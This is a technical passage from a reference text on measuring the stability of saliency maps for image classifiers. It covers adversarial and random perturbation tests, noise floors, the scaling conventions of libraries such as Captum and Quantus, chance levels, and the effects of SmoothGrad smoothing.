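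To estimate the tiny probabilities, they used subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For example, it first finds the tenth of perturbations that change the map most, then explores around them to find the tenth that change it even more, and so on. Five such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. For MNIST they count 15,000 samples, against 11.3 million for random sampling with the same accuracy. But each new sample involves a chain of steps, and every step requires a new map. At the 250 steps they recommend, 15,000 samples need up to 3.75 million maps, about a third as many as random sampling (calculation made for this reference). The reduction is far larger for CelebA, where random sampling would need about 900 trillion samples.

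If the explanation method is differentiable, a search can use derivatives to calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the distance between the two maps. It moves the image in the direction that increases this distance most, then repeats. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks worked this way. A recent example is *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026), which explains log-probabilities instead of raw class scores to match the theory of network training it builds on. As a result, the search has a usable derivative even in a ReLU network, where the gradient of a raw score is constant within each linear piece. The search also scales each map to length 1 and subtracts a small penalty if the predicted log-probabilities change.

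They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then scored 500 images with both random noise and the search. The table gives the mean change in the map for normal training, where the largest possible change is 2.

| Explanation method | Random noise | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.25 | 0.12 |
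| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method under random noise but the second least stable under the search, so testing it only with noise would have missed the inputs that change its maps most.

But the search did worse than random noise for three methods. A true maximum can't be lower than an average over the same inputs, so either the search failed or the random noise was larger than the perturbations it tried. The search took only 10 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1, so if each step had an L2 length of 0.01, it covered at most a tenth of the radius. It also follows smooth changes in the log-probabilities, so it can't detect a kink ahead where the gradient will jump. For attention maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues took 50 steps of size 0.05 because the changes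 were often smaller, so scores for attention maps aren't directly comparable with scores for the other methods.

The choice of test also affected the comparison of training methods. For the plain gradient, training with a high learning rate and training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly, both scored 0.15 under random noise. Under the search, the high learning rate scored 0.10 and sharpness-aware minimisation scored 0.30.

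A sensible approach is to use both random sampling and a search started from several random inputs, then keep the largest change found by either method. The result is only a lower bound on the true maximum, since an upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee about the map.

### Explanation methods that are themselves random

LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE, SmoothGrad and VarGrad all rely on random samples, so two runs on the same image give different maps. A stability score includes this difference as if the change in the input had caused it. The size of the difference, called the noise floor, can be measured by rerunning the method on the unchanged image with new seeds and comparing each map with the original. The noise floor should use the same number of runs as the stability score and combine them in the same way, because the maximum of 50 differences will be higher than their mean.

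A score near the noise floor does not measure the effect of changing the input. Above the floor, when the norm is L2, the square of the measured change is roughly the sum of the squares of the rerun noise and the input's effect. If reruns typically differ by 3 and the change in the input alone would move the map by 4, the measured change is about √(3² + 4²) = 5. Subtracting the squares recovers the input's effect, √(5² − 3²) = 4, whereas subtracting the floor directly would give 2. This applies to typical changes, not to maxima.

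More samples lower the floor slowly. Yeh and colleagues averaged 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. If the individual maps typically lie a distance s from their mean, two such averages differ by about 0.1s, while two averages of 50 copies would differ by 0.2s (calculations made for this reference). Yeh and colleagues left out the results for KernelSHAP on ImageNet because they were too noisy.

Using the same seed for both images removes much of the randomness, because the method uses the same masks or noise each time. The score is then closer to the effect of the input alone. But that score describes the method with only one seed, so it is better to repeat the whole calculation with several. People who run the method without fixing the seed will see changes from both the input and the randomness, so the noise floor is worth reporting as well.

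LIME's software draws superpixels from the image itself, and Huang and colleagues found that slight noise can change them even when the seed is fixed. On MNIST, about 69% of random perturbations typically gave a LIME map with a correlation below 0.4 with the original. When they kept the original superpixels, the typical probability of such a map fell to about 1 in 700 trillion, and the lowest correlation the genetic algorithm found rose from almost 0 to 0.36. On CIFAR-10, keeping the original superpixels also made large changes extremely rare under random noise, but the search still found a map with a correlation near 0.

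Huang and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP give inconsistent maps from run to run if they use fewer samples than there are superpixels (about 40 in their tests). On CelebA, increasing the number of samples from 50 to 500 reduced the typical probability of a large change in the LIME map from 31% to 0.4%. More samples did not help on MNIST, where the superpixels were the main problem.

Randomness is especially damaging to the local Lipschitz estimate. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same image differ by 0.05. An input at a distance of 0.001 will then have a ratio of about 50, and one at 0.00001 a ratio of about 5,000, even if the model treats all these inputs identically. A search for the largest ratio will tend to move towards the original image and find only noise.

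Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report reruns on unchanged inputs, so their scores for LIME and SHAP may include some of this noise. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier in a simple example with two features, which suggests the noise was small there. Images have many more features to estimate, and the LIME and SHAP searches on images used the same kind of random sampling.

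Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that the average Lipschitz estimate for logistic regression across 20 datasets was 2.17 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP. They explained the model's log odds, which are a linear function of the features, so LIME's high score must come from how it calculates or scales its map rather than from curvature in the model.

### Computing cost

Recomputing maps takes up almost all of the running time. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 maps on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the 64-by-64 images in CelebA, Input×Gradient took 0.062 seconds and LIME took 740 seconds, about 12,000 times as long. Integrated Gradients took 0.28 seconds and SHAP took 693. The table uses these times to estimate how long different tests would take (calculations made for this reference).

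| Test | Maps needed | Input×Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random perturbations, 1 image | 51 | 0.003 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 50 random perturbations, 100 images | 5,100 | 0.3 seconds | 63 minutes |
| Genetic algorithm, 1 image | 500,000 | 31 seconds | 4.3 days |
| Genetic algorithm, 100 images | 50 million | 52 minutes | 428 days |

These figures assume that the processor handles many maps at once, and larger images and networks take longer. Measuring the noise floor with an equal number of reruns roughly doubles the computing time for random sampling. A thorough search is practical for fast methods. For LIME and SHAP, most researchers will have to limit the search to a few images or to a small number of perturbations per image, and a low score may then only mean that the search was too short.

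## Scaling the maps and reading the software's output

A stability score depends on the scale of the map, however thorough the search is. Doubling the weights and biases of a network's last layer doubles every class score, so the network still picks the same class, but its plain-gradient map and all three stability scores also double.

Explanation methods differ in scale by much more than a factor of two. The plain gradient gives the change in the class score per unit of brightness, whereas Attention Rollout gives shares of attention that add up to 1. Most software therefore rescales the maps or divides the change in the map by some other quantity, but libraries do this in different ways under the same name, max-sensitivity.

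### What each library computes

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, divides the norm of the change in the map by the norm of the original map and returns the largest result. With this map-norm scaling, a score of 0.2 means that the largest change found was 20% of the original map's norm. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, uses the same scaling.

MindSpore and Captum treat an all-zero map differently. Grad-CAM can produce such a map because it sets negative totals to zero. MindSpore then returns "not a number". Captum divides by 1, so the unscaled change for that image is averaged with the scaled changes for other images.

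attribench, a library for benchmarking explanation methods, divides each map by its own largest absolute value, then takes the L2 norm of the difference. It doesn't divide again, so the score grows with the number of values in the map. If every value in the rescaled map changes by 0.1, the score is 2.8 for a 28-by-28 map and 38.8 for a map with 150,528 values (calculation made for this reference). The function also recomputes the maps instead of using the ones the user has stored. Someone who has added up the colour channels in the stored maps will still get a score for maps with separate channels.

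tint, the code of the time-series library time_interpret, adapts Captum's function into a local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the map by the norm of the perturbation. The description above the code is wrong: it still has Captum's sentence about normalising scores by the magnitude of the original maps, which this function does not do.

Quantus lets the user choose separate norms for the numerator and denominator. Both are Frobenius norms by default, but the documentation does not specify which array's norm is used in the denominator. It could be the original map, as in Captum, or the input image, and Quantus' page on norm functions describes them as suitable for either. Dividing by the norm of the image is input-norm scaling, which gives very different numbers from dividing by the norm of the map.

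Users can check which array their version of the library passes to the denominator function by supplying a function that prints its input. Alternatively, they can make the explanation function return maps scaled to length 1 and the denominator function return 1. The score is then the distance between the two scaled maps, whichever array the library passes.

The version of Quantus matters because the code has changed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists a fix to the max-sensitivity file in version 0.4.2, but doesn't describe the fault. Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of normalising maps, which affects users who turn normalisation on. The release notes also list a fix in version 0.2.2 to the indentation of an "LLE metric", presumably the local Lipschitz estimate included in Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*. In Python, indentation determines which lines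 a loop repeats, so such a fix can alter the scores.

| Library and score | Scaling | Default radius | Default samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, max-sensitivity | Change divided by the norm of the original map | 0.02 | 10 |
| attribench, max-sensitivity | Change between maps whose largest absolute value is 1 | None | None |
| Quantus, max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity | Change divided by a second norm (array not identified in the documentation) | 0.2 | 200 |
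| tint, local Lipschitz estimate | Change divided by the norm of the perturbation | 0.02 | 10 |

Different default settings alone can make scores from Quantus and Captum incomparable. Suppose a map changes in proportion to how far the input moves along one direction that involves many pixels. With uniform noise, Quantus' default radius of 0.2 gives ten times the score that Captum's 0.02 gives, and the largest of Quantus' 200 draws is about 1.6 times the largest of Captum's 10. The same map would therefore score about 16 times higher in Quantus, even if both used the same formula (calculation made for this reference).

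Reporting "default settings" doesn't identify what someone ran either. Quantus' introductory guide and its *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb* both use 10 samples, but the guide uses a noise bound of 0.2 and the tutorial uses 0.1. Quantus' reference page for average-sensitivity describes the default noise as Gaussian, but the function's definition on the same page specifies uniform noise. Both reference pages also describe normalisation as on by default, although the definitions turn it off. When the description and the definition differ, Python follows the definition.

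Captum passes the radius to a user-written noise function only if that function accepts a second argument. If the function doesn't, changing the radius has no effect, and Captum shows no warning.

Captum's *Metrics* page documents max-sensitivity beside infidelity, a faithfulness error equal to the mean squared gap between the output changes a map predicts and the actual changes. Captum does not scale infidelity by default. If a map predicts changes of 2 and 4 but the output changes by 1 and 2, the infidelity is (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5. With the scaling option on, Captum first multiplies the predictions by the best-fitting number, here 0.5, and the infidelity drops to 0 (calculation made for this reference). Halving the map would also reduce the default infidelity to 0 but would leave Captum's max-sensitivity unchanged.

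According to the same page, which cites Ghorbani and colleagues, models with high explanation sensitivity are prone to adversarial attacks. But the attacks in that study left the predicted label unchanged, so a high score is not evidence that the model's predictions are easy to change.

### Three methods under seven conventions

Take a picture with two pixels, (0.3, 0.4), and a single altered copy, (0.33, 0.44). The picture has a norm of 0.5 and the perturbation has a norm of 0.05. Three explanation methods give these maps:

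| Method | Map of the original | Map of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 40) | (30, 50) |
| B | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.06) |
| C | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |

Method A's map changes by 10. The original map has a norm of √(30² + 40²) = 50, so the score under map-norm scaling is 10 / 50 = 0.2. Dividing the change by the norm of the picture instead gives 20, and dividing it by the norm of the perturbation gives 200.

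If we first scale both maps to length 1, they become (0.60, 0.80) and about (0.51, 0.86), which are 0.10 apart. If we scale each map's largest value to 1, they become (0.75, 1) and (0.6, 1), which are 0.15 apart. The next table gives the scores for all three methods (calculations made for this reference).

| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 10 | 0.028 | 5 |
| Divide by the norm of the original map (Captum, MindSpore) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
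| Scale both maps to length 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Scale each map's largest absolute value to 1 (attribench) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Divide by the norm of the input | 20 | 0.057 | 10 |
| Divide by the norm of the perturbation (tint) | 200 | 0.57 | 100 |
| Scale both maps to length 1, then divide by the norm of the perturbation (*FRInGe*) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 0 |

Each method is the most stable under at least one convention. B is the most stable without scaling because its map values are tiny, even though its two pixels swap ranks. A is the most stable under map-norm scaling. C is the most stable when both maps are rescaled, because its second map is exactly twice its first, so rescaling makes them identical.

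Whether C is stable depends on how people use its maps. Software for viewing heatmaps often stretches each map to fill the colour range, which would make C's two heatmaps look the same. Scaling both maps suits that use. But the scores from Integrated Gradients add up to a difference in the model's output, so doubling them changes the explanation, and map-norm scaling counts that change.

Map-norm scaling can also give a large score simply because the original map is small. In a two-class model whose log odds are a linear function of the pixels, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times a fixed pattern. If a perturbation lowers p from 0.9999 to 0.999, the gradient becomes about ten times larger and the score is about 9. The reverse change gives a score of only 0.9. Scaling both maps to length 1 gives a score of 0 in both directions (calculations made for this reference). A few very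 confident predictions could therefore dominate an average under map-norm scaling, even though the pattern in their maps never changed.

Input-norm scaling still favours methods with small values, because on any one image it divides every method's change by the same number. It also makes the score depend on the image's brightness and pixel scale. A mid-grey 224-by-224 colour image has a norm of about 194 on a 0-to-1 scale and about 49,500 on a 0-to-255 scale (calculation made for this reference). Dividing by such large numbers can make any map look stable, which may be why random maps scored only about 0.01 in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*.

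### Scaling in published work

Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity without scaling, but in their experiments they scaled every map to unit norm "to allow fair comparisons". Someone who implements only the definition will get different numbers from theirs.

One of their tables does not fit this description either. It compares an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist adversarial attacks. For the ordinary network, the plain gradient scores 2.32 and guided backpropagation scores 2.36. Two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so these scores can't have come from maps of length 1. KernelSHAP scores 0.35 both in this table and in the main MNIST results, but the plain gradient scores 0.56 in the main results. The table appears to mix scaled and unscaled scores.

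The table shows that adversarial training reduced the plain gradient's score about elevenfold, from 2.32 to 0.21. Yeh and colleagues argue that this training favours small gradients, so if the scores are unscaled, part of the drop may reflect smaller values in the maps rather than greater stability. KernelSHAP's score fell much less, from 0.35 to 0.23.

*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, still gives the unscaled formula for both max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity. The method adds noise separately to each kind of input, such as text or images. When a map covers several kinds of input, the kind with the largest scores can dominate an unscaled norm.

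Descriptions in words can add to the confusion. *NoiseGrad* (2021), which introduces an explanation method that adds noise to a model's weights, gives the usual formula, which takes the norm of the difference between the two maps, but describes the calculation as subtracting their Frobenius norms. The results can differ. If the map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), all of the importance has shifted to the other pixel and the formula gives 1.41, but subtracting the norms gives 0 because both maps have a norm of 1.

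### Chance levels

A scaled score of 0.6 may look fairly good, but its meaning depends on what two unrelated maps would score. Suppose that each map has many values, drawn independently from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two such values has a mean square of 2σ², because the variances add. A single value has a mean square of μ² + σ². With many values, the score under map-norm scaling is therefore close to

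chance level = √(2σ² / (μ² + σ²))

For signed Gaussian values, μ is zero and the chance level is √2, or about 1.41. For the absolute values of standard Gaussian values, μ² is 2/π and σ² is 1 − 2/π, which gives a chance level of √(2 − 4/π), or about 0.85. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12 and a mean square of 1/3, which gives √(1/2), or about 0.71.

The table applies the same formula to other kinds of map. The rows with rescaling or colour channels assume a 224-by-224 image (calculations made for this reference).

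| Values in the two unrelated maps | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Signed Gaussian | 1.41 |
| 5% of pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 1.38 |
| Half of the pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 1.00 |
| Absolute values of Gaussian numbers | 0.85 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest absolute value across three Gaussian colour channels | 0.57 |
| Signed Gaussian, stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Uniform between 1 and 2 | 0.27 |

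A score of 0.6 is much better than chance for a signed map but slightly worse than chance for a map like Simonyan and colleagues', which keeps the largest absolute value across colour channels.

Scaling both maps to length 1 gives almost the same chance levels, because two large random maps of the same kind have nearly equal norms. The score is then √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity of the maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 correspond to similarities of 0.98, 0.875 and 0.5. The score of 1.15 that Yeh and colleagues reported for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.34 (calculations made for this reference).

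attribench's chance levels depend on the size of the map. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 11 for an MNIST digit and about 158 for a 224-by-224 colour image (calculation made for this reference). A score of 20 would be worse than chance on the first dataset and very good on the second.

The values in a real map aren't independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, and photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so maps of two unrelated photographs may overlap more than the formula predicts. Comparing each image's map with the same method's maps of other images gives a better estimate of the chance level. The comparison should use the same scaling and, as with the noise floor, as many other maps as there are perturbations.

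### Absolute values and constant offsets

Taking absolute values cannot raise a score under map-norm scaling. For any two numbers a and b, the gap between |a| and |b| is at most the gap between a and b, so the change in the map shrinks or stays the same. The norm of the original map does not change, because squaring removes the sign. If a perturbation reverses the sign of every value in the map, the score is 2 with signs and 0 without them. When the sign distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it, the lower score hides a complete reversal of the evidence.

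Both maps also need the same processing. Quantus accepts maps that the user computed earlier and makes new ones for the perturbed images. If the user took absolute values only in the first set, a signed Gaussian map that never changed would score 1.41 under map-norm scaling, the same as two unrelated maps. Half of its values would appear to change by twice their size, which gives √(4 / 2) (calculation made for this reference). Quantus' example takes absolute values when it computes the maps and also turns on the score's option for absolute values.

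Adding a constant to every value in both maps can lower the score even more. The constant cancels out when we subtract one map from the other, but if the values are positive, adding a positive constant increases the original map's norm, so the score falls. For unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance level is 0.71. Adding 1 to every pixel reduces it to 0.27, and adding 10 reduces it to 0.04 (calculations made for this reference). The maps are still unrelated, and the pixels in each keep the same ranking.

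Plotting code can cause this by accident, because it often stretches a signed map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which adds a constant. Two unrelated Gaussian maps would score 1.41 before this step and about 0.30 after it. A method whose maps went through the plotting code could therefore look more stable than one whose maps did not. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the score removes the offset, but it also removes any real change in the average level.

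Scaling by the largest absolute value doesn't prevent the problem. Adding 1 to values that range from 0 to 1 doubles the largest value, which halves attribench's score.

### Settings to report

Hedström, Weber and colleagues write in *Quantus* (2023) that evaluation results can be "highly sensitive" to how researchers set up the metrics, and that different preprocessing and normalisation can lead to contrasting results. To interpret a stability score, readers therefore need to know these settings as well as the radius and number of samples. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) tests the repeatability of two faithfulness scores by computing each one 100 times on the same 256 images and comparing the variance between repeats with the variance across all the measurements. The same test would be useful for stability scores, because it would show whether a difference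 between two of them is larger than the sampling noise.

A published score should come with the following information:

- The formula, including what it divides by and how it treats an all-zero map, with the name and version of the software.
- Everything done to the maps before scoring: absolute values, combining colour channels, setting negative values to zero, stretching to a fixed range and resizing.
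- The norm used for the change in the map and the norm that defines the radius.
- The radius, the pixel scale and the type of noise, and whether the noise came before or after standardising the pixels.
- The number of random samples, or the search method and its budget.
- The output explained (the raw class score, the probability or its logarithm), whether the class stayed fixed, and what happened to perturbed images that changed the prediction.
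- The settings and seeds of the explanation method, with the noise floor if the method is random.
- The number of images, the mean and median scores, and the variation between repeated runs.
- The chance level for maps of the same kind, processed in the same way.

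## Why smooth maps score well

An explanation method can get a perfect stability score by ignoring the input. If it returns the same map for every picture, max-sensitivity, average-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are all zero. Even a fixed bright spot in the middle would score zero, and it would often fall on the object. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a "vacuous" explanation is the best possible one if sensitivity is the only criterion.

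Real methods can move towards this extreme by averaging the map over many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, or by spreading each score over neighbouring pixels, as a blur does. Averaging smooths the map across inputs, while blurring smooths it across pixels, and a map can have either kind of smoothness without the other. The plain gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so its sensitivity is zero even if the map looks noisy. A map with one soft blob looks smooth, but the blob could jump from a dog to a ball when the image barely changes.

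### Averaging over noisy inputs

Yeh and colleagues prove a limit on how much an averaged map can change:

max-sensitivity of the averaged map at x ≤ mean of the original max-sensitivity over noisy copies of x

If we add the same noise patterns to x and a nearby input y, each noisy copy of y differs from the matching copy of x by exactly y − x. The maps of the two copies therefore differ by at most the original max-sensitivity at that copy of x. The change in the averaged map is the average of these differences. Since the norm of an average can't exceed the average of the norms, the averaged map changes by at most the average of the original max-sensitivities at the noisy copies of x. If the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and the change is smaller than this limit.

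The slope of ReLU(x − 1), the function from the earlier example, jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. With a radius of 0.05, its max-sensitivity at x = 0.99 is 1. Averaging the slope over uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction turns the jump into a ramp between 0.8 and 1.2, and max-sensitivity drops to 0.125. The theorem gives an upper bound of 0.25, because a quarter of the noisy copies lie within 0.05 of the kink.

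At x = 0.90, however, averaging raises max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.125, because some of the noisy copies reach the kink even though it lies outside the radius. Averaging has replaced a large instability at a few inputs with a smaller one at many (calculations made for this reference).

The theorem applies to unscaled maps. Where gradients cancel, averaging also shrinks the map, and map-norm scaling can undo the improvement. For example, f(x) = sin(10x) / 10 has slope cos(10x). Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 multiplies the slope by about 0.14 at every x. Max-sensitivity and the norm of the map at x both fall by this factor, so the score under map-norm scaling does not change (calculation made for this reference).

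Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant. They state that if the norm of the gradient never exceeds M and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the constant is at most M / (2σ), however many pixels the image has. The distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely, so the two averages use nearly the same gradients. More noise increases the overlap.

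The factor of 1/2 is too small. The slope of f(x) = M|x| jumps from −M to M at zero, and after averaging it rises there at about 0.80M / σ. Replacing 1/2 with 0.80 gives a bound that always holds (calculation made for this reference). Even with the larger factor, smoothing improves on the plain gradient of a ReLU network, whose Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit near a kink.

For photographs, though, the bound is too loose to help much. Two averaged gradients can never differ by more than 2M, so a bound above 2M adds nothing. With σ = 0.2, the bound passes 2M once the L2 distance between the inputs exceeds about 0.5. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step. Uniform noise with Captum's default radius of 0.02 has an L2 length of 4.48, about nine times the 0.5 threshold (calculations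 made for this reference).

The bound also describes an average over infinitely many noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels, and their experiments needed far fewer copies than the theory predicts. They also found that SmoothGrad became stable with fewer copies when the noise was smaller, which seems to contradict the bound. A likely reason is that more noise makes the individual gradients differ more, so an average of only a few is less reliable, even though the exact average would be more stable.

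### Blurring across pixels

Suppose a map has one bright pixel, and a small change to the input moves it to the next pixel. One value falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so the change has a norm of √2. The original map has a norm of 1, so the score under map-norm scaling is 1.41, the same as for two unrelated signed maps. A Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 8 pixels that moves by one pixel scores about 0.09, because nearly every pixel keeps almost the same value.

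When a blob with standard deviation s moves d pixels, its cosine similarity to the original is c = exp(−d² / 4s²), and the score is √(2 − 2c). The table gives results for several sizes, calculated for this reference.

| Distance moved | Single pixel | Blob, s = 2 | Blob, s = 8 | Blob, s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 8 pixels | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 32 pixels | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.67 |

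Moving the largest blob 32 pixels, a seventh of the width of a 224-pixel image, gives less than half the score of moving a single pixel by one. Grad-CAM has a similar advantage over methods that score individual pixels. On several of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, its grid is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

Kamath and colleagues object that pixel-by-pixel comparisons penalise small shifts too heavily, as the single pixel's high score illustrates. When comparing maps by rank correlation, they therefore replace each pixel's score with the average over a small square window around it. They prove that this averaging never increases the L2 distance between two maps, so any known limit on how far the plain gradient can change also applies to the averaged version.

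Like the theorem about noisy inputs, this proof does not cover scaled scores. Blurring lowers a scaled score only if the fine detail is less stable than the rest of the map. For example, if a small change to the input adds 0.1 to every value in a checkerboard map of 1s and −1s, the score under map-norm scaling is 0.1. A 3-by-3 blur shrinks the checkerboard values to a ninth of their size but leaves the added 0.1 unchanged, so the score rises to 0.9 (calculation made for this reference).

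If all the values are positive, blurring also pulls them towards their mean, which has much the same effect as adding a constant offset. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 score 0.71. After a 9-by-9 blur, each pixel is the average of 81 values, and the two unrelated maps score 0.09 (calculation made for this reference), the same as the 8-pixel blob that moved by one pixel.

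### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Yeh and colleagues argue that some smoothing can make a map more faithful as well as more stable. They measure faithfulness by infidelity, where lower is better.

Yeh and colleagues argue, in part, that a very unstable map must sometimes be wrong. Suppose the maps for two nearly identical pictures predict that hiding a patch will lower the output by 5 in one and by 1 in the other. If the actual effects differ by at most 1, at least one prediction must be wrong by 1.5 or more. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if a map changes much more than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high at some nearby input.

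They illustrate the benefit of smoothing with a function of two inputs, a and b. Its gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) each time the difference between a and b passes a whole number. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a very wide region, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

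Agarwal and colleagues showed that, with Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad's exact average equals the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the network's outputs for the same noisy copies. They call this linear fit C-LIME because it is a simplified version of LIME for continuous features. SmoothGrad therefore summarises the network's behaviour over a region, while the plain gradient describes it at a single point.

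Yeh and colleagues also give conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × mean infidelity of the original maps over noisy copies

C₁ is small if the model's response varies little across the noisy copies, relative to the errors in the maps' predictions. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the maps for different copies err in opposite directions, so the errors cancel when averaged. For example, if C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the smoothed map has at most 62.5% of the mean infidelity of the original maps (calculation made for this reference).

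The theorem is stated for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71. However, it is useful only when C₁ is below 0.25, because above that its upper bound is negative and a mean squared error can't be. It guarantees an improvement on the mean only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. The paper does not report C₁ or C₂ for a real network, so the practical case for smoothing depends on its experiments.

Those experiments date from 2019 and used 50 images from each dataset. The smoothing noise had an L-infinity radius of 0.2, and the max-sensitivity scores are for maps scaled to unit norm. Most of the gradient maps are Input×Gradient.

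| Dataset | Explanation method | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST | Input×Gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input×Gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
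| ImageNet | Input×Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Infidelity fell in every row, but on ImageNet it fell by only 0.01, which could easily be chance with 50 images. Max-sensitivity fell in every row except Input×Gradient on CIFAR-10, where it was 1.15 both before and after smoothing. One possible reason, suggested by the sine example, is that averaging shrank the maps by as much as it shrank the changes in them. Random variation between averages of 200 noisy copies may also have contributed.

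A map can have low infidelity and still be unstable. Yeh and colleagues designed an explanation called Square, which has the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes random squares from the image. On MNIST, its max-sensitivity (0.24) and infidelity (0.46) were both low. On ImageNet, it had the lowest infidelity of all the methods (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). That max-sensitivity corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 between the original map and the most different one they found.

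Square was bound to do well on infidelity in the ImageNet test, because the test removed the same kind of squares whose effect Square is built to predict. Some of its instability may also come from the random samples used to compute the map. Square needed one score for each 2-by-2 block of pixels, or 12,544 scores for a 224-by-224 image, and these were estimated from 20,000 samples (calculations made for this reference).

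Yeh and colleagues also varied the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling. Someone who chose the radius by max-sensitivity alone would therefore smooth beyond the point where the map is most faithful.

### The cost to faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, focus more on that later rise in error. They prove that smoothing a model with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust but can also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four networks. They also prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free".

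This is consistent with Yeh and colleagues, who show that smoothing can reduce infidelity, not that it always will. The result depends largely on the size of the input change being tested. In the example with two inputs, raising a from 20 to 20.05 raises the output by 0.05. The plain gradient predicts this exactly, whereas the smoothed map predicts 0.025. For the large rise in b, the smoothed map was right and the plain gradient was wrong. Yeh and colleagues also prove that the map with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient as the changes to single pixels shrink towards zero. A faithfulness test with tiny changes will therefore tend to favour the unsmoothed map, while one that removes whole patches may favour the smoothed map.

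Some later work defines faithfulness so that smoothing can't improve it. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) measures how close a SmoothGrad map stays to the plain gradient, which is perfect by this measure, and shows that the map moves further away as the noise increases. The paper also measures a different kind of stability, based on how much the maps change when the network is trained on a different random sample of data. More noise made the maps more stable in this sense too.

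Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, gives a reason to care how far a saliency map is from the plain gradient. The plain gradient of a ReLU network looks grainy because the network relies on fine detail in the image. SmoothGrad removes the grain by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. This average equals the gradient of the network's average output over the same noise, so SmoothGrad explains a smoother surrogate rather than the network itself. Yeh and colleagues mention that this averaged network could also be used to make the predictions. SmoothGrad would then be the exact gradient of the model in use, and would be stable without being any less faithful to that model.

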